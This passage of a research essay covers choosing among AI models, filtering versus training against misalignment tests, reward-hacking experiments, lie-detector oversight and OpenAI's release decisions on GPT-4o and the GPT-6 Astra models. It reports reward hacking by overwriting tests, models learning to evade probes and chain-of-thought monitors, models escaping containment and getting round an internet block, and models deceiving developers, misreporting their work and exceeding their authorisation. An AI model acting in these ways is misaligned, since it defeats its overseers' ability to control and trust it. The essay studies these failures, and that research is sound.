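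There are several plausible reasons. The theoretical limits cover people who deliberately exploit the test, whereas most entrants were trying to make better predictions. Luck has little effect on scores when test sets are large, and similar entries share much of the same luck. But contests like these are a favourable case. When candidates are nearly equal, luck can still account for most of the winner's lead, as it did for Chang and colleagues' checkpoints. The contests also compared two scores of the same kind, so the results can't show whether either score measured what people wanted.

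### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when a language model is increasingly optimised against an imperfect reward model. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and called its output the gold score. They then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on labels from the large one. They optimised a language model against the proxies using either reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers to each prompt and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. With both methods, the gold score first rose with the proxy score, then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

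They described the results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The gain in gold score was roughly

d(α − βd) for best-of-N, and
d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same improvement, so equal divergence doesn't mean equal pressure on the proxy. The two methods lost gold score at similar rates relative to the rise in proxy score. This experiment therefore doesn't show that selection is safe while training is unsafe. Selection has limited Goodhart effects mainly because N is usually small.

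For the best of eight, d is only 1.1. If the gold score peaked at d = 3, which corresponds to about 22,000 answers per prompt, the βd term would reduce the gain at N = 8 by about 18%. These curves were fitted to choices among answers, and nobody has fitted them to choices among checkpoints, so the estimate gives only a rough idea of the scale.

Developers often add a penalty for KL divergence to reinforcement learning to keep the model close to the original, hoping this limits how much it can exploit the judge. Kwa and colleagues later proved that this can fail when rewards are heavy-tailed. A model can behave like the original almost all the time but very occasionally produce an answer with an enormous reward. Its average reward can then be arbitrarily high while its divergence stays close to zero and its answers are no more useful on average.

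Training can also raise a score in ways that don't carry over to other tests. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on three mixtures of data. As the share of data from Chatbot Arena rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test built from Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its accuracy on MMLU fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objects that the Arena-style test has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a model as the judge. The result therefore doesn't show what would happen with real voters, but it does show that training can greatly raise one proxy score while barely changing another.

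Checkpoint selection often adds to the optimization pressure from training. Reinforcement learning pushes every candidate towards whatever its reward model overrates, and a developer who then picks the checkpoint with the highest reward selects for the same errors again. Choosing with a different judge would help to the extent that its errors differ, but two judges built from the same base model, or trained on the same people's ratings, may well overrate the same answers.

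## Whether a pass/fail test filters bad models or corrects training

A developer with a test for bad models can run it on finished models and discard those that fail, or use it during training and penalise the model for failing. In March 2025, Matt MacDermott argued that these two uses lead to very different results. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a later post about which tests belong in training, restates his example.

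Suppose a developer has a list of training ideas, and an idea picked at random has a 10% chance of producing an aligned model, meaning one with the goals its developer intended. The test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones.

### Testing finished models

Of 100 models trained this way, about 10 will be aligned and 90 misaligned. Nine of the aligned models pass, and so do nine of the misaligned ones, so half of the 18 passing models are aligned. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

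P(aligned | pass) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 50%.

Since 18% of models pass, the developer has to train 1/0.18, or about 5.6, models on average to get one that passes. If the attempts are independent, the first model to pass is as likely to be aligned as any other that passes, however many failures came before it. If the developer instead keeps the highest scorer from a pool of models, the winner's score overstates its quality more as the pool grows.

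The calculation is easier to adapt when written as odds. The odds that a passing model is aligned equal the odds before the test multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the pass rate of aligned models divided by the pass rate of misaligned ones. Here it is 0.9/0.1 = 9, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds.

| Aligned before the test | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Aligned among those that pass | Runs per pass |
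|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 10% | 90% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% | 5.6 |
| 1% | 90% | 10% | 8% | 9.3 |
| 1% | 90% | 45% | 2% | 2.2 |
| 0% | 90% | 10% | 0% | 10 |

MacDermott concedes that the test may be weak and that aligned models may be rare. With a base rate of 1% and a likelihood ratio of 2, only about 2% of passing models are aligned. If no training idea works, a developer who keeps trying will still get a passing model after ten runs on average, and that model will be misaligned.

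Several weak tests could together provide as much evidence as one strong test if their errors were independent. Passing seven tests with a likelihood ratio of 2 each would raise the probability that a model is aligned from 1% to 56%. But if each test passes 90% of aligned models and 45% of misaligned ones, only about one run in 118 would pass all seven. A misaligned model that recognises a test can also behave well just until the test ends, so more misaligned models pass and the test provides weaker evidence of alignment.

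### Penalising failure during training

MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to circumvent, meaning that any misaligned model that fails has weights very close to those of a misaligned model that passes. A penalty for failing pushes the weights towards some model that passes, and the nearest one may be just as misaligned. If this happens in every run, all the models pass, the likelihood ratio falls to 1, and the chance of alignment stays at 10%.

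He compares this to offering a large prize to someone who speaks French. If you stop strangers and ask them to translate a sentence, the first to succeed probably speaks French. If you advertise the sentence and the prize on a poster one street away, people can look up the translation before they reach you, so the winner may not speak French.

The 50% figure follows mathematically from the assumptions, but the 10% figure is a judgment about how training behaves, as MacDermott acknowledges. Bayes' rule still applies when the developer trains against the test, but using it requires the base rate and pass rates of the models this new training process produces, and nobody can calculate those from the old rates.

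The penalty might also make some models aligned. Of the 90 misaligned models, 81 would have failed the test. Suppose the penalty makes a fraction f of these aligned and teaches all the other failing models to pass without changing their values. Every model then passes, and the share that is aligned is

10% + 81% × f.

With f = 0 this gives MacDermott's 10%. With f = 49% it gives 50%, the same as discarding failures, but takes one run instead of 5.6. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how often a penalty fixes the fault rather than hiding it.

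Clymer (2025), in *Does training against misalignment remove it?*, expects such training to remove bad behaviour in general. He hypothesises that a model's propensities change faster than its capabilities, so it would stop misbehaving before it became good at concealment. But he is proposing experiments on the question, and he says strong results could change his mind in either direction.

### The case for training on the test

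In a comment on MacDermott's post, dil leik og called the claim that filtering is fundamentally better an oversimplification. A longer published reply makes this case in terms of odds. Training on a test may reduce its likelihood ratio, but it may also raise the base rate, and the developer should care about the product of the two. In the reply's example, a drop in the likelihood ratio from 9 to 1 does no harm if the base rate rises from 10% to 50%, and any larger rise is an improvement.

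The reply argues that this is most plausible early in training, when a model is too weak to fake good behaviour. If values formed early tend to persist, rewarding good behaviour at that stage could produce more aligned models, even if a capable model could later pass the test without being aligned. A badly chosen test could do the opposite. For example, rewarding a model for confessing few mistakes may favour models that never admit any.

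The reply also points out that developers can't afford to discard many large training runs. In MacDermott's example, three runs have only a 45% chance of producing at least one pass. If the developer's policy is to release the third model whatever its result when the first two fail, the released model will be aligned just 23% of the time. Training against the test would match that rate if it fixed only 16% of the failures. A developer willing to release nothing avoids this problem but may end up without a model.

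### Experiments that use one detector both ways

The experiments closest to MacDermott's comparison discard individual answers rather than whole models. In reinforcement learning, a detector can flag answers that earn a reward by cheating. The developer can then either penalise those answers or screen them out so they don't affect the weights. Screening is only a partial version of filtering, because the model still trains on the answers that pass.

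*Steering RL Training* compared penalties and screening on Qwen3-4B, a small model trained to solve programming problems. The model could cheat by overwriting the function that tested its code. Without any countermeasure, it did so in about 79% of its answers after training. With a perfect detector, penalties reduced cheating to about 0% and screening to 0.9%.

Surprisingly, some cheating remained even after screening with a perfect detector. The detector flagged an answer only if the code passed the model's own test but failed the real ones. Some answers solved the problem correctly but also overwrote the test, so they stayed in the training data and the habit of overwriting tests spread. Screening only stops rewarding cheating and doesn't directly discourage it as a penalty would.

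The researchers also deliberately made the detector wrong in 10% or 30% of cases. Penalties still reduced cheating more than screening did, but they did more damage to programming skill, probably because they were sometimes applied to honest code. Each set-up had only three training runs.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) is a larger study of the same loophole, with ten runs per set-up. It used two realistic detectors: a larger language model acting as judge, and a probe, which is a small classifier applied to the model's internal activity. In most runs, the model still learned to cheat when the researchers penalised answers flagged by either detector.

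In the runs with the probe, the model first found ways of cheating that the probe already missed. Later, its internal activity shifted, which made the probe worse at recognising cheating. Screening prevented this shift entirely, which supports MacDermott's claim that a test stays more accurate when developers use it only to reject. But models in the screened runs could still learn the kinds of cheating that the probe had missed from the start. With the judge, screening had no benefit over penalties.

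Stronger penalties suppressed cheating better but put more pressure on the model to evade the detector. In the most extreme set-up, 40% of runs degenerated into giving only wrong answers.

*Steering RL Training* had found that a probe-based penalty eliminated cheating. The difference may come from the probes' training data. That study trained its probe on answers to problems from the same dataset, while the larger study trained its standard probe on other kinds of data. The larger study also trained the model for twice as many steps, giving it more time to find the probe's weaknesses.

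Wong and colleagues also tested MacDermott's assumption that the test is easy to circumvent. They created artificial detectors with 90% or 70% accuracy by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Penalties based on these detectors worked as well as, or better than, penalties based on real detectors that were at least as accurate before training. Random errors have no pattern for a model to exploit. A test's accuracy on finished models therefore doesn't determine how well it works in training, and a 90% accurate test could have a high or low f depending on the pattern of its errors.

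Training against a check can also improve behaviour substantially. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) compared matched training runs, some in which a checker rewarded only valid attempts and others in which the reward ignored validity. In one setting, the share of valid attempts ended 12 percentage points above the starting model's, and the paper attributes about 1 point of that gain to selection and about 11 to improvement. This is a favourable case, because the checker could directly verify what the researchers wanted, and nobody has such a checker for alignment.

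Whether training with a lie detector makes models more honest seems to depend on how many lies the detector catches. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an earlier study by the research organisation FAR AI that used a lie detector when labelling training data. Under reinforcement learning, when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, models learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, they lied less than 25% of the time. Keeping the model close to an honest starting point also helped.

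In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach with larger models. With a detector set to catch 99% of deceptive answers, the rate of undetected deception after training was 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 14% for one with 405 billion. Giving flagged answers a negative reward worked about as well as sending them to a trusted reviewer, as long as the detector rarely flagged honest answers.

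That condition failed when the researchers trained the detector on a different dataset. When set to catch 90% of lies, the original detector flagged 0.3% of honest answers from a Llama model and 1.9% of those from a Qwen model. Detectors trained on other data flagged up to 14% for Llama and 67% for Qwen. False alarms like these would also cause a developer filtering whole models to discard more good ones.

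Using a detector to select training examples can have side effects on traits it wasn't meant to judge. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, researchers fine-tuned models on answers that a separate reward model picked from the models' own outputs. The reward model only chose among existing answers, but training on its choices changed the models' weights. The training tended to reduce some kinds of misalignment but consistently increased sycophancy.

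### When failures share a cause

MacDermott gets 50% by assuming that each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success. But successive runs often use nearly the same method, so one failure makes the next more likely.

Suppose a method is equally likely to be good, in which case half of its models are aligned, or hopeless, in which case none are. The developer doesn't know which it is and uses the same 90% accurate test. A good method's models pass 50% of the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1), and a hopeless method's pass 10% of the time. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is

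(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.225/0.30 = 75%.

After five failures, the odds that the method is good have fallen to 0.5^5 : 0.9^5, or about 1 to 19. If the sixth model passes, it has only a 19% chance of being aligned.

| Failures before the first pass | Chance that the method is good, before the pass | Chance that the passing model is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 1 | 36% | 66% |
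| 2 | 24% | 55% |
| 3 | 15% | 42% |
| 5 | 5% | 19% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 1% |

All these passing models have the same test result, so anyone deciding on a release needs to know how many earlier models failed. A developer who retries the same method until a model passes ends up with an aligned model 45% of the time (90% if the method is good and zero if it is hopeless), after six runs on average. Switching to a new method after every failure would keep the chance at 75% and take 3.3 runs on average.

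But new methods may not be independent either. The published reply acknowledges that ideas for alignment come from a single community whose members talk to one another. If alignment is harder than they think, most of their methods may fail together. Each failure should then lower a developer's confidence in the untried methods as well as in the one that failed.

The reply concludes that developers should use good tests mainly to learn which methods fail, preferably on runs they never intend to release. Suppose the developer first trains ten small models with a method and continues only if at least three pass. A good method meets this standard 95% of the time and a hopeless one 7% of the time, so a method that meets it has a 93% chance of being good. If a full-sized model trained with that method then passes on the first try, it has an 89% chance of being aligned, compared with 75% without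 the small runs. This assumes that small models show the same faults as large ones, but some faults may appear only in more capable models.

In Wong and colleagues' programming experiment, every run on the standard set of hard problems learned to cheat when no detector was in use, so discarding runs could not have produced an honest model. When the researchers mixed in easier problems, which gave the model more chances to earn rewards honestly, only 60% of runs learned to cheat. Filtering then became possible because some runs were worth keeping.

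### How a filter becomes training

Developers usually read a failed model's bad answers, change the recipe and retest, so the test shapes later models as well as filtering out bad ones. After enough rounds, they may find a recipe that produces models with the same fault in a form the test misses. The 50% calculation no longer applies, because the later models aren't random draws from the original list of ideas.

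Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) automated this cycle in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. AI agents tried to correct ten faults, including deception and sycophancy, in models with roughly two to seven billion parameters. An agent proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes, received the model's benchmark scores, and used them to plan the next attempt. The agents tried 44 to 221 methods for each fault. The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's scores and perfect scores.

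This process could have produced methods that worked only on the benchmarks the agents could see, so the researchers hid another benchmark from them. For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. This is evidence that changing a recipe in response to failures can correct a fault, at least when several different tests measure it and the models are small.

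Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to study further. Because the benchmark had influenced that choice, their final test was a separate audit in which another model held long conversations with the trained one. They also excluded 2.4% of 1,601 agent attempts for cheating. Some agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, which is the same as repeating a pass/fail test until the model passes by chance.

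How a developer responds to a failed test affects whether the next model behaves better or is just harder to catch. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests describing the misbehaviour in general terms, finding a principle that rules it out, and training the model on that principle. The developer can also repair the training task that rewarded the misbehaviour. Both seem more likely to fix the cause than penalising the model whenever the test detects a fault.

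Even a targeted correction can be too narrow. Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with researcher Owain Evans describes attempts to repair misaligned models by adding good data or fine-tuning them again. The repaired models looked almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but the misalignment often returned when prompts resembled the context in which they had learned it. A developer who retested with only ordinary prompts would have passed these models.

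OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports similarly narrow effects from a change to the training recipe. Researchers trained a model on documents about AI systems behaving badly. Its alignment scores fell on tests that resembled the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. On more realistic tests, models trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored about the same as those trained on documents about badly behaved AI. A developer who judged a recipe change only by tests similar to the new training data could greatly overestimate its effect.

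Tests kept out of this cycle for the final verdict are most useful if they make different mistakes from the tests that guided training. Wong and colleagues found that this can be hard to achieve. In three runs where they trained a model against one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in the training fell by 30% to 34%.

A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, could provide a more independent test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers generally avoid training this reasoning to "look nice", so that it remains useful for monitoring. But keeping the test separate from training also requires the training software to work as intended. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error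 exposed the chains of thought of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to the training signal and went unnoticed for a long time. This may have taught the models to write reasoning that looks acceptable, so a clean chain of thought is weaker evidence that they are aligned.

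## What recorded release decisions conveyed

Outsiders know enough about two OpenAI release decisions to trace whose judgments affected them. In April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, despite its testers' doubts, and began withdrawing it three days later. In September 2026, it decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behavior in internal tests.

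### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI published its own explanation a week after the release. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

According to the investigation, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes, hoping to improve its science, its coding and vaguer traits such as intuition. They then A/B tested the few that scored best for intelligence and safety on some users. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. In its explanation, OpenAI doesn't mention HH or daily return, though it lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure.

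Both sources report that expert testers had doubts, but they differ on how clearly the testers had identified the problem. OpenAI says some testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in extravagant language. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the company had a more specific warning than its own account describes, although it is unclear whether the people who made the decision had read that discussion.

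OpenAI says it launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints about absurd flattery started at once, and by Sunday the company had decided that the model wasn't behaving as it should. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

If the shortlist held five versions, picking HH conveyed at most 2.3 bits of information, and the launch decision added at most one more. Those bits mostly concerned what users liked in a short trial. If OpenAI would have launched HH whatever its testers thought, the launch conveyed nothing about their judgment, however careful it was.

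### Why the scores missed the flattery

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no release test for it. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic, a rival developer, had built a sycophancy test in 2022.

The A/B test could not fill this gap because it measured approval, and flattery tends to raise approval. In the update, OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a training reward, so both the training and the test favored responses that users liked.

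In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A longer trial might have helped, since a compliment that pleases someone once may annoy them by the tenth time, but observing users for longer helps only if the developer also measures something other than whether they like the product. Daily return already covers more than a single reply, and it favoured HH.

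There was already reason to be careful with usage as a measure of quality, because a version that brings people back more often isn't necessarily better for them. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study of 981 people, and those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused this, since unhappy people may talk to a chatbot more.

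Small trials are also poor at finding rare harms. After the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a test group of 10,000 users would include about seven such people. A developer would need about 34,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate at the usual 5% significance level. The developer would also have to look for the signs, and in April 2025 OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for psychological distress.

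### A fallback with the same fault

OpenAI described the version it restored as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, an update from late March, and report that GG was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had admitted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering, and GG was one of them. OpenAI could have gone back further, but it didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

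When OpenAI restored GG, it accepted all of GG's traits together, and the decision shows only roughly how it weighed them. Suppose a version's worth is its capability minus w times its flattery, where w is the weight OpenAI gives to flattery. Suppose also that GG scored four points higher than the older version on capability and two points higher on flattery, and that HH scored one point higher than GG on capability and three points higher on flattery. If OpenAI preferred GG to the older version, 4 − 2w is positive, so w is below 2. If it preferred GG to HH, 1 − 3w is negative, so w is above 1/3.

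An outsider can infer only a range for the weight from a choice among three packages, and with these invented numbers the range is wide. Even that inference assumes that nothing else mattered, but OpenAI may also have wanted a version it could restore quickly. The original launch of HH doesn't show that OpenAI gave flattery a low weight, because the company hadn't measured how much HH flattered users.

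OpenAI's first correction, late on Sunday night, was to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. It restored GG afterward. The company says the prompt change quickly reduced much of the harm. But making the model itself less flattering than GG, with the same skills, took new training. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default that August, was less validating and pushed back more against delusional ideas.

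### From a rejection to a reason

Withdrawing a model doesn't by itself show what was wrong with it, just as a rare veto carries several bits of information without identifying the fault. OpenAI's explanation of its withdrawal added a judgment that users' approval doesn't excuse flattery and a diagnosis of how the flattery arose.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams examined what went into HH and found that training had put too much weight on conversations that users liked. OpenAI's diagnosis is more tentative. The update combined changes to user feedback, memory and data freshness, among others. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

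Even with only those three changes, the fault could have seven possible causes: any one change, any pair or all three together. Identifying the right one takes up to 2.8 bits of information, which developers need for the next training run in addition to information about values. They could find the cause by training eight versions, one for each combination of the three changes, including none, and measuring the flattery in each. OpenAI usually tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them, so it can't detect such interactions until the combined model exists, and it then needs a test that detects the fault.

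OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It proposed an optional "alpha" phase in which interested users would give direct feedback before release.

A behaviour test preserves the judgment behind a rejection so that the developer can apply it again. Suppose staff write 200 conversations and mark which of two replies in each is more flattering. Their marks carry up to 200 bits of information, and the developer can use them to compare every later candidate. A rollback with no recorded reason affects only the withdrawn model, and the developer could repeat the mistake in the next training recipe.

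The benefit depends on how developers respond to the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test built after OpenAI models escaped containment in July 2026 and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards used in its public version, went beyond the target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI attributes the newer model's better alignment to changes ranging from the mix of pre-training data to how it graded answers in reinforcement learning.

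Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the incident, said that such a sharp fall in specific bad behaviours suggests "whack-a-mole" rather than a cure for the drives behind them, according to the AI news site Transformer. A real cure would also bring the rate down to zero, so the fall from 48% to zero doesn't show which of the two happened.

A different test gives Greenblatt's view some support. The UK's AI Security Institute simulated similar events and saw GPT-6 Astra contribute malicious code to a project outside its task and invent identities to deceive the developers. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the institute found the new model more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out such attacks. So the new model did better than the older one on one measure of staying within scope and worse on another. This doesn't prove that its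 values had become worse, because it may also be better at carrying out attacks, which could raise its rate even if it were no more willing to attack.

### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra. On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, the company confirmed that it would not release the model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it told users about the work it had done.

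The model had improved in other ways. NDTV Profit reports that it showed less "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. But internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. It sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and it tried to use outside tools even when that could be unsafe. According to Mint, it sometimes carried on with a project without asking for permission.

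Jain described the decision as a trade-off, and the improvement may be connected with the faults. An agent that keeps trying after it meets an obstacle has more chances to exceed its authority than one that stops. If the same training produced both the persistence and the overreach, OpenAI would have needed a new training recipe that rewarded persistence only within the user's limits, rather than more checkpoints from the old one.

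According to the press reports, researchers raised the problem and Jain explained the decision, but the reports don't identify who had the final say. They show that a company can hold back a model even when doing so puts it at some disadvantage.

The refusal also fits the commitment of May 2025, which listed deception among the faults that could block a launch. In 2025, however, testers had only an impression to set against good scores. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the previous model, included tests of whether the model obeyed restrictions and whether it deceived users. Staff who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra could therefore point to test results. We can't tell from this decision whether OpenAI would now hold back a high-scoring model because experienced testers disliked it.

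OpenAI paused training of its most capable models at about the same time, but for a different reason. On 20 September, a research model in training had got around a block on internet access and contacted a public chatbot. The company says the model wasn't GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI responded to that incident by cutting off internet access before training resumed, so the cutoff doesn't show what it changed because of the rejected release.

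### What came after the rejection

The objection stopped one model, but OpenAI's other releases continued. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that a company spokesperson said more models were on the way. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a document for GPT-6.1 Terra and October updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the refusal. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the company's claims that the model was more efficient at difficult tasks and produced documents and spreadsheets that followed users' directions more closely.

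The safety results were less clearly an improvement. According to the system card summary quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model released with it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra for two faults, one of which was similar to this.

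GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse on this point, and GPT-6.2 Astra may have improved enough to meet the same standard. Or OpenAI may have accepted a fault in November that it would have rejected in September, because the model was better in other ways. The comparisons thezvi quotes are with GPT-6 Astra, so they can't show which explanation is right. Scores for all three versions on the same test, together with the release threshold, would show whether the model had improved or OpenAI had changed its standard.

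The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. thezvi argues that similar alignment scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground, since tests become more misleading as models recognise them. That is a fair reason to trust the scores less, but a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so recognition alone doesn't show that the model's true values got worse.

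### Comparing versions in system cards

A system card can convey much more than the release decision it accompanies because it describes changes trait by trait. The card for GPT-6.2 Astra stated that reporting got worse while most other alignment scores held steady, so the next training team could see which trait to investigate. They could not have learned about the regression from the approval alone.

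The tests also change between versions. In September's card for GPT-6 Astra, the section on deceiving users had a test called "Coding Deception" and one involving a broken search tool. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card published on 7 October for updated versions of those models, lists "Blocker Deception" alongside the broken search tool. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also includes "Blocker Deception". The name suggests that the test checks whether a model admits what stopped it from finishing a task, though it may be a revised form of the coding test.

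The dates don't establish that OpenAI developed the new test in response to the rejected model. According to the change log of the GPT-6 Astra card (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI had updated some alignment tests by 22 September, six days before news of the refusal. A better test may instead have exposed the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra.

On the same date, OpenAI added scores for GPT-6 Astra on the updated tests. Without these scores, nobody could tell whether a later model's results differed because the model had changed or only because the tests were harder. The company also corrected GPT-6 Astra's results on HealthBench, a set of health questions, because it had set up the earlier evaluation incorrectly. Such an error in the older model's score can make a successor that performs the same look better or worse.

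These comparisons rarely show which change in training caused a change in behaviour. OpenAI altered both the data and the grading between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so the fall from 48% to zero on the scope test can't be attributed to either change alone. To identify the cause, a developer would have to train versions that differ in one ingredient at a time and report the rejected versions as well as the released one. Published cards mostly cover released models, so they leave out the failures that would be most informative.

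### Whose values the choices convey

The choice of HH seems to express users' values, since users preferred it, but it also served a commercial aim. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that OpenAI had hired an audience-measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the product, which was controversial inside the company. By April 2025, the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, defended this by saying that people's return shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is often true, but users' wishes and OpenAI's interest in growth both favoured HH, so its release doesn't show which of them OpenAI was following.

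Cases in which the two conflict are more revealing, but OpenAI's record in those cases is mixed. When it launched GPT-5, it planned to retire GPT-4o. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that users protested and that within days OpenAI kept the old model for paying customers. In October 2025, Turley told staff that the safer new version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Yet in January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February, despite renewed protests. By then only 0.1% of users, perhaps 100,000 people, chose it each day, so the company was giving up little growth.

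Users also disagree with one another. Those in the A/B test liked HH, those who complained loudest after its release hated it, and some of GPT-4o's admirers later missed the warmth that others had found sycophantic. No single release could satisfy all of them, so a company makes a value judgment when it decides how to combine their reactions. A lonely user who talks to the product all day has more weight than someone who asks for a recipe if the company counts every click, but the same weight if it counts each person once.

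OpenAI has partly addressed this by letting people choose among personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". Each choice conveys something about the user, and one company decision no longer has to serve everyone. This works well for matters of taste but less well when the preference is part of the problem, because someone with delusions may pick the personality that agrees with them. Staff still have to decide which options not to offer anyone.

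Staff judgment mattered more in the refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra, but it again matched the company's interests. After a summer of security incidents, an agent that exceeded its authority and misreported its work could have driven away OpenAI's customers and led to regulation. The refusal is good evidence that the company considered the faults serious, but weaker evidence of whether it objected to dishonesty itself or to the likely consequences of being caught with such a product.

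Commercial pressure also makes release decisions harder to interpret. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, during what Altman called a "code red" over competition. Washington Examiner's *OpenAI launches new ChatGPT model focused on providing ‘professional’ assistance* quotes Fidji Simo, a senior executive, as saying that the extra resources had helped but weren't the reason for releasing it that week. GPT-6.2 Astra came out while OpenAI was raising money, and days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. The timing of these releases doesn't prove that commercial pressure changed either decision.

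Such pressure can have a larger effect earlier, when managers set the goals that engineers train towards. If the goal is more daily users, engineers will try training recipes that might bring people back, and most of the candidates that testers receive will already reflect that aim. Testers can object to the most flattering candidate, as they did with HH, but they have to choose from the versions that were trained.

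## What happens when the chosen model supplies the next round's training data

Suppose a developer trains eight candidates for every release, always from the same recipe, and chooses among them with a judge accuracy of 0.5. The release will on average be 0.71σ better than an ordinary candidate, in the tenth round as in the first. The gains don't accumulate because nothing about the chosen model reaches the next pool of candidates.

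The source may also get worse. If newer web text shifts the average candidate by 0.1σ in a harmful direction each round, the shift will cancel the gain from selection after about seven rounds, leaving the developer's pick no better than an average candidate from the first pool.

Developers can build the next round of models from the one they chose, either by training its weights further or by training new models on answers it writes. Inheritance is the degree to which the chosen model's traits pass to these successors. If inheritance is high, the next candidates start out roughly as good as the chosen model, and gains can accumulate over rounds.

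### A breeder's equation for models

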